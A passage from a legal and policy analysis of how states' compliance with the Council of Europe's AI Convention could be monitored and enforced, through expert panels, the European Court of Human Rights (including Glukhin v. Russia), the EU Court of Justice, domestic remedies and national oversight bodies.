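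The rules of procedure could achieve a lot, and sooner, by providing for a common questionnaire, publication of every report, written evidence from campaign groups, and independent rapporteurs to prepare the discussion. The Parties must adopt the rules by consensus, so this works only if none of them objects at the start. The rules also could not easily give outsiders a right to enter a country or demand documents from it.

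The remaining option is Article 23(6), under which the Conference may propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of engaging experts. The ministers can set up independent monitoring without a new treaty. Berrih and de Perthuis de Laillevault describe a category of monitoring bodies based on ministers' resolutions or declarations. These include the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, whose independent members report on every member state.

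The best model for such a panel may be the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, a Council of Europe treaty from 1995. Like the AI Convention, it is a framework treaty with broad duties that involve many government departments, since it covers schools, languages, the media and public life. Governments report on what they have done, and an Advisory Committee of independent experts examines the reports and gives an opinion. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, makes the final assessment after receiving that opinion.

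An AI panel like this would be weaker than the minorities committee, whose role is written into its treaty. Parties would have no treaty duty to answer the panel's questions, and the ministers who created it could let it lapse. It would still give the Conference a second account to compare with each government's own. Much would depend on the EU, whose 27 member states hold a majority of the 46 seats on the Committee of Ministers.

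## Review by courts and national oversight bodies

A panel of experts could tell the Conference of the Parties that a government's report was wrong, but it could not order the government to change anything, as a court can. No international court supervises the AI Convention, so any legal compulsion has to come from courts that apply other laws and from the national oversight bodies that each Party sets up.

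### Disputes between governments

Under Article 29 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), Parties that disagree about what the treaty means or how to apply it must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". Those means could include arbitration or the International Court of Justice, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report refers to the options listed in the UN Charter. But both sides have to agree on the procedure, so a government that expected to lose could refuse to go to court. Both must also consent before the Conference steps in, and it can then only help them reach a friendly settlement.

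Article 29 also gives no role to the people most likely to have a complaint. A claimant who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm would need another government to take up her case, and that government could only negotiate.

### Who wanted judges involved

The main proposals for judicial oversight of the Convention were about national courts. Ævarsdóttir wanted Article 14, on remedies, or the explanatory report to mention "judicial authorities" or "judicial review". She noted that the European Convention on Human Rights requires a judge to hear a complaint in some circumstances, but not all. Her amendment would have applied only where a country's existing obligations required access to a court, so it would mainly have restated those obligations rather than created a new right.

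The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked for an explicit right to an effective remedy, including review of automated decisions by a human, who would not have to be a judge. The European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, ENNHRI and Equinet, focused on giving national supervisory authorities strong regulatory powers. None of these proposals would have let individuals sue a government before an international court for breaking the AI Convention.

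### Glukhin v. Russia

People can already sue governments at the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The court cannot rule that a country has broken the AI Convention, but many harmful uses of AI would break both treaties. The court's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first ruling by an international court on whether using facial recognition on a person's data respected human rights.

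In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days, and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. By his account, officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A Moscow court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

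Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges accepted that the police had used it, because nobody had offered another explanation for how they identified him so quickly, and the government did not answer the Court's direct question about it. The government had also defended the arrest by citing a decree on cameras that could detect "target persons" in the underground, which the judges took as an implicit admission.

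In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights had strong doubts about the quality of Russian law, which allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, however minor the offence. But it decided the case on whether the police had needed to use facial recognition. The Court called the technology "particularly intrusive", especially when used live, and found that here it also revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The police had used it over a peaceful protest that endangered nobody. The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

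The judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general. Cocito (2024) stresses that they found it highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. A police force with tighter rules and a more serious crime to investigate might well win a similar case.

### How monitoring helps a court

Outside research helped Glukhin make up for the missing police records. The judges referred to a 2022 report by OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights media project, on arrests made after protests had ended. It found that police did not acknowledge facial recognition in their files and often wrote only that an officer had "identified" somebody. This made it more plausible that the police had used facial recognition on Glukhin without recording it.

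When they assessed how intrusive the technology was, the judges also cited non-binding guidelines on facial recognition from the Convention 108 committee on data protection. The guidelines became part of the reasoning in a binding judgment, and the same could happen to the AI Conference's recommendations. Stoyanova notes that the Court routinely uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret its own, and expects the AI Convention's principles to help develop human rights law. The Court could therefore cite a recommendation against a government that ignored it, but only if the Conference had agreed on something specific enough to quote.

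The Court has also used GREVIO's work as evidence. In *J.L. v. Italy* (2021), a case about how Italian courts had treated a woman who reported a gang rape, the Court cited GREVIO's report on Italy to show that stereotypes about women persisted there. An expert report on how a country's police use AI could help claimants in a similar way. A government's own report would be less useful, unless it contained an admission.

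### Getting governments to obey

Glukhin applied to the Court in January 2020 and won in July 2023. The judgment became final that October, more than four years after his protest. The Council of Europe had already expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The Court could still hear the case because the events took place before Russia left the Convention.

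Russia also remains legally bound to carry out the judgment, as the Council of Europe's *Russian Federation* page explains. The Committee of Ministers still supervises its execution, but Russia does not co-operate. The Law Society of Ireland's *Pending Russia cases 44% of ECtHR files* puts Russia's unpaid compensation at more than three billion euros, so Glukhin has probably not received his.

Russia's expulsion does not fully explain this. The Council of Europe's *Register of just satisfaction concerning the Russian Federation* includes €10 million from a case brought by Georgia, which Russia should have paid by April 2019, nearly three years before it was expelled. With interest, the debt had reached about €13.6 million by July 2026.

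Russia is an extreme case, and it has not signed the AI Convention. The signatories' records vary widely. The Council of Europe's *Information relating to payment awaited or information received incomplete* (2026) counts the cases in which a government has not fully shown that it paid. In March 2026 there were 433 such cases for Ukraine, which is fighting a war, three for Switzerland and one for the United Kingdom. Norway was not on the list.

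Changing laws or institutions takes longer than paying compensation. Leading cases often call for such changes, and 85 of the 194 that the Committee of Ministers closed in 2025 had been pending for more than five years, according to the Law Society of Ireland. Courts can order measures that GREVIO can only recommend, but their orders may not bring reform any faster.

### What Strasbourg can reach

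The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. The 15 that are Council of Europe member states fall under the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. The other six, including the EU, do not, although Uruguay is subject to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

The EU should eventually join the European Convention on Human Rights, because its treaties have required it to since 2009. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a first accession agreement in 2014, and negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised one in 2023, but the EU has still not joined. All 27 member states have, so a person could sue France at the European Court of Human Rights over French police cameras but could not sue an EU agency there over the agency's AI system.

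The Court reaches further into national security than the Conference is likely to, because the European Convention, unlike the AI Convention, has no blanket exemption for it. As Ævarsdóttir pointed out, a government that uses AI for security must still have a legal basis and show that any interference with people's rights is necessary and proportionate. The Court can therefore examine systems that never appear in a government's report, if somebody finds out about them.

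The Court is less useful against companies because it only hears cases against states. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a private employer's software would have to show that the state had failed to protect her. The Court also generally accepts cases only from victims who have already tried the national courts. A government that bought a risky system and never assessed it could be breaking the AI Convention for years before anybody had a case to bring. A reviewer who asked to see the risk assessment could spot this much sooner.

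### The EU's Court of Justice

EU law may provide the strongest way to compel compliance. Once the AI Convention is in force, it will bind the EU's institutions and its member states, even though the member states are not Parties. National courts could then ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to interpret it. The Commission could take a member state to that court for breaching the Convention, and the court could fine the state if it ignored the ruling. The court could also review whether EU legislation was compatible with the Convention.

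Individuals would find the Convention harder to use in court. The Court of Justice lets people rely directly on a treaty provision only if it is clear, precise and unconditional, and a duty to "adopt or maintain measures" is unlikely to qualify. In a 2011 case about Slovak brown bears, the Court held that individuals could not rely directly on a vague article of an environmental treaty, but it still told national judges to interpret their procedural rules in line with that article as far as possible.

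Most cases would probably be decided under the AI Act. Stoyanova notes that when the EU signed the Convention, it decided to implement it "exclusively" through that act and other EU law. The AI Act's rules are more detailed than the Convention's, which makes them easier to enforce in court. The Commission's double role is the weak point, since it would decide whether to sue a member state and also speak for the Union in the Conference. It might be reluctant to publicise problems that it had left out of the Union's report. Private litigants could still reach the EU Court of Justice through the national courts.

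None of this would help people in Norway, Japan or Canada to enforce the Convention against their own governments.

### Complaints at home

For most people, the realistic place to complain is in their own country. Article 14 of the AI Convention requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and consistent with the Party's legal system. Council of Europe member states must already provide an effective remedy under the European Convention, so Article 14 adds little for them. For other countries, the duty depends on which other treaties they have ratified.

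The more useful part of Article 14 requires parties to ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. The documentation must go to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. Those people must receive enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed".

A rule like this could have made it much easier for Glukhin to prove what the police had done. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report allows exceptions for public order and security, which police would readily invoke. It also leaves each Party to judge whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and what "substantially informed" means. A government could decide not to tell a suspect about a camera system on the grounds that it only gave officers a lead, which they then checked themselves.

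Article 14 also requires Parties to give people an effective way to complain to "competent authorities". The final text does not mention courts, so Ævarsdóttir's amendment failed on this point. A Party could name a regulator or an ombudsman as the competent authority, although its other obligations may still entitle people to a judge. According to the explanatory report, public interest organisations may also bring complaints in some situations, if national law allows it. This would help when many people each suffer a small harm, or do not know that an AI system was involved.

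Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. Drafts published in 2023 mentioned human review. Ævarsdóttir wanted to restore it, but the negotiators left it out of the treaty, and it appears only as an example in the explanatory report.

### National oversight bodies

Article 26 could make up for some of these gaps, because an oversight body does not have to wait for a victim to sue. Each Party must have at least one such body and ensure that it works "independently and impartially" with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". In 2023, ENNHRI and Equinet asked for a list of minimum powers, and Ævarsdóttir proposed a shorter list in 2024, but the final article names none of those powers.

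| Power | ENNHRI and Equinet | Ævarsdóttir | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Handle complaints | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Issue decisions | Yes | Not listed | Not named |
| Impose administrative sanctions | Yes, as appropriate | Not listed | Not named |
| See source code | Yes, in confidence | Not listed | Not named |
| Report periodically | Not listed | Yes | Not named |

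The two networks' list is sensible, even though they had an interest in the outcome because their members were obvious candidates for the oversight role. A body that cannot investigate has to rely on what the government tells it, as the Conference of the Parties does. "Necessary powers" should include at least the power to investigate, but a government could argue that an advisory body was enough.

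Independence is also open to interpretation. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, oversight bodies should have "functional" independence, meaning sufficient distance from the officials they scrutinize, but may be "embedded within particular government bodies". On a fair reading, a unit that answered to the head of the police could not oversee police cameras, but a unit in another ministry might be able to. ENNHRI and Equinet wanted formal as well as functional independence, which would have made oversight by another ministry much harder to defend.

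Article 26(2) further limits the oversight body, which oversees the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". A government that implemented those obligations narrowly could therefore try to restrict the body to the same narrow version.

A good national body could do more than any international one. It could visit a welfare agency at short notice, work in the local language, and test a system before anyone lost their benefits. Many countries have bodies they could build on. ENNHRI and Equinet together represent more than 60 public bodies in over 40 European states, and some of these already handle complaints about AI.

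Such a body could also improve self-reporting. Ævarsdóttir suggested that governments could draw on its periodic reports when they write to the Conference. The treaty does not require this, but the Conference's rules on the format of reports could ask every Party to attach its oversight body's own assessment, unedited. Other governments would then get a second opinion without sending anyone to the country, though the assessment would be of little use if the ministry that wrote the government's report also wrote the assessment.
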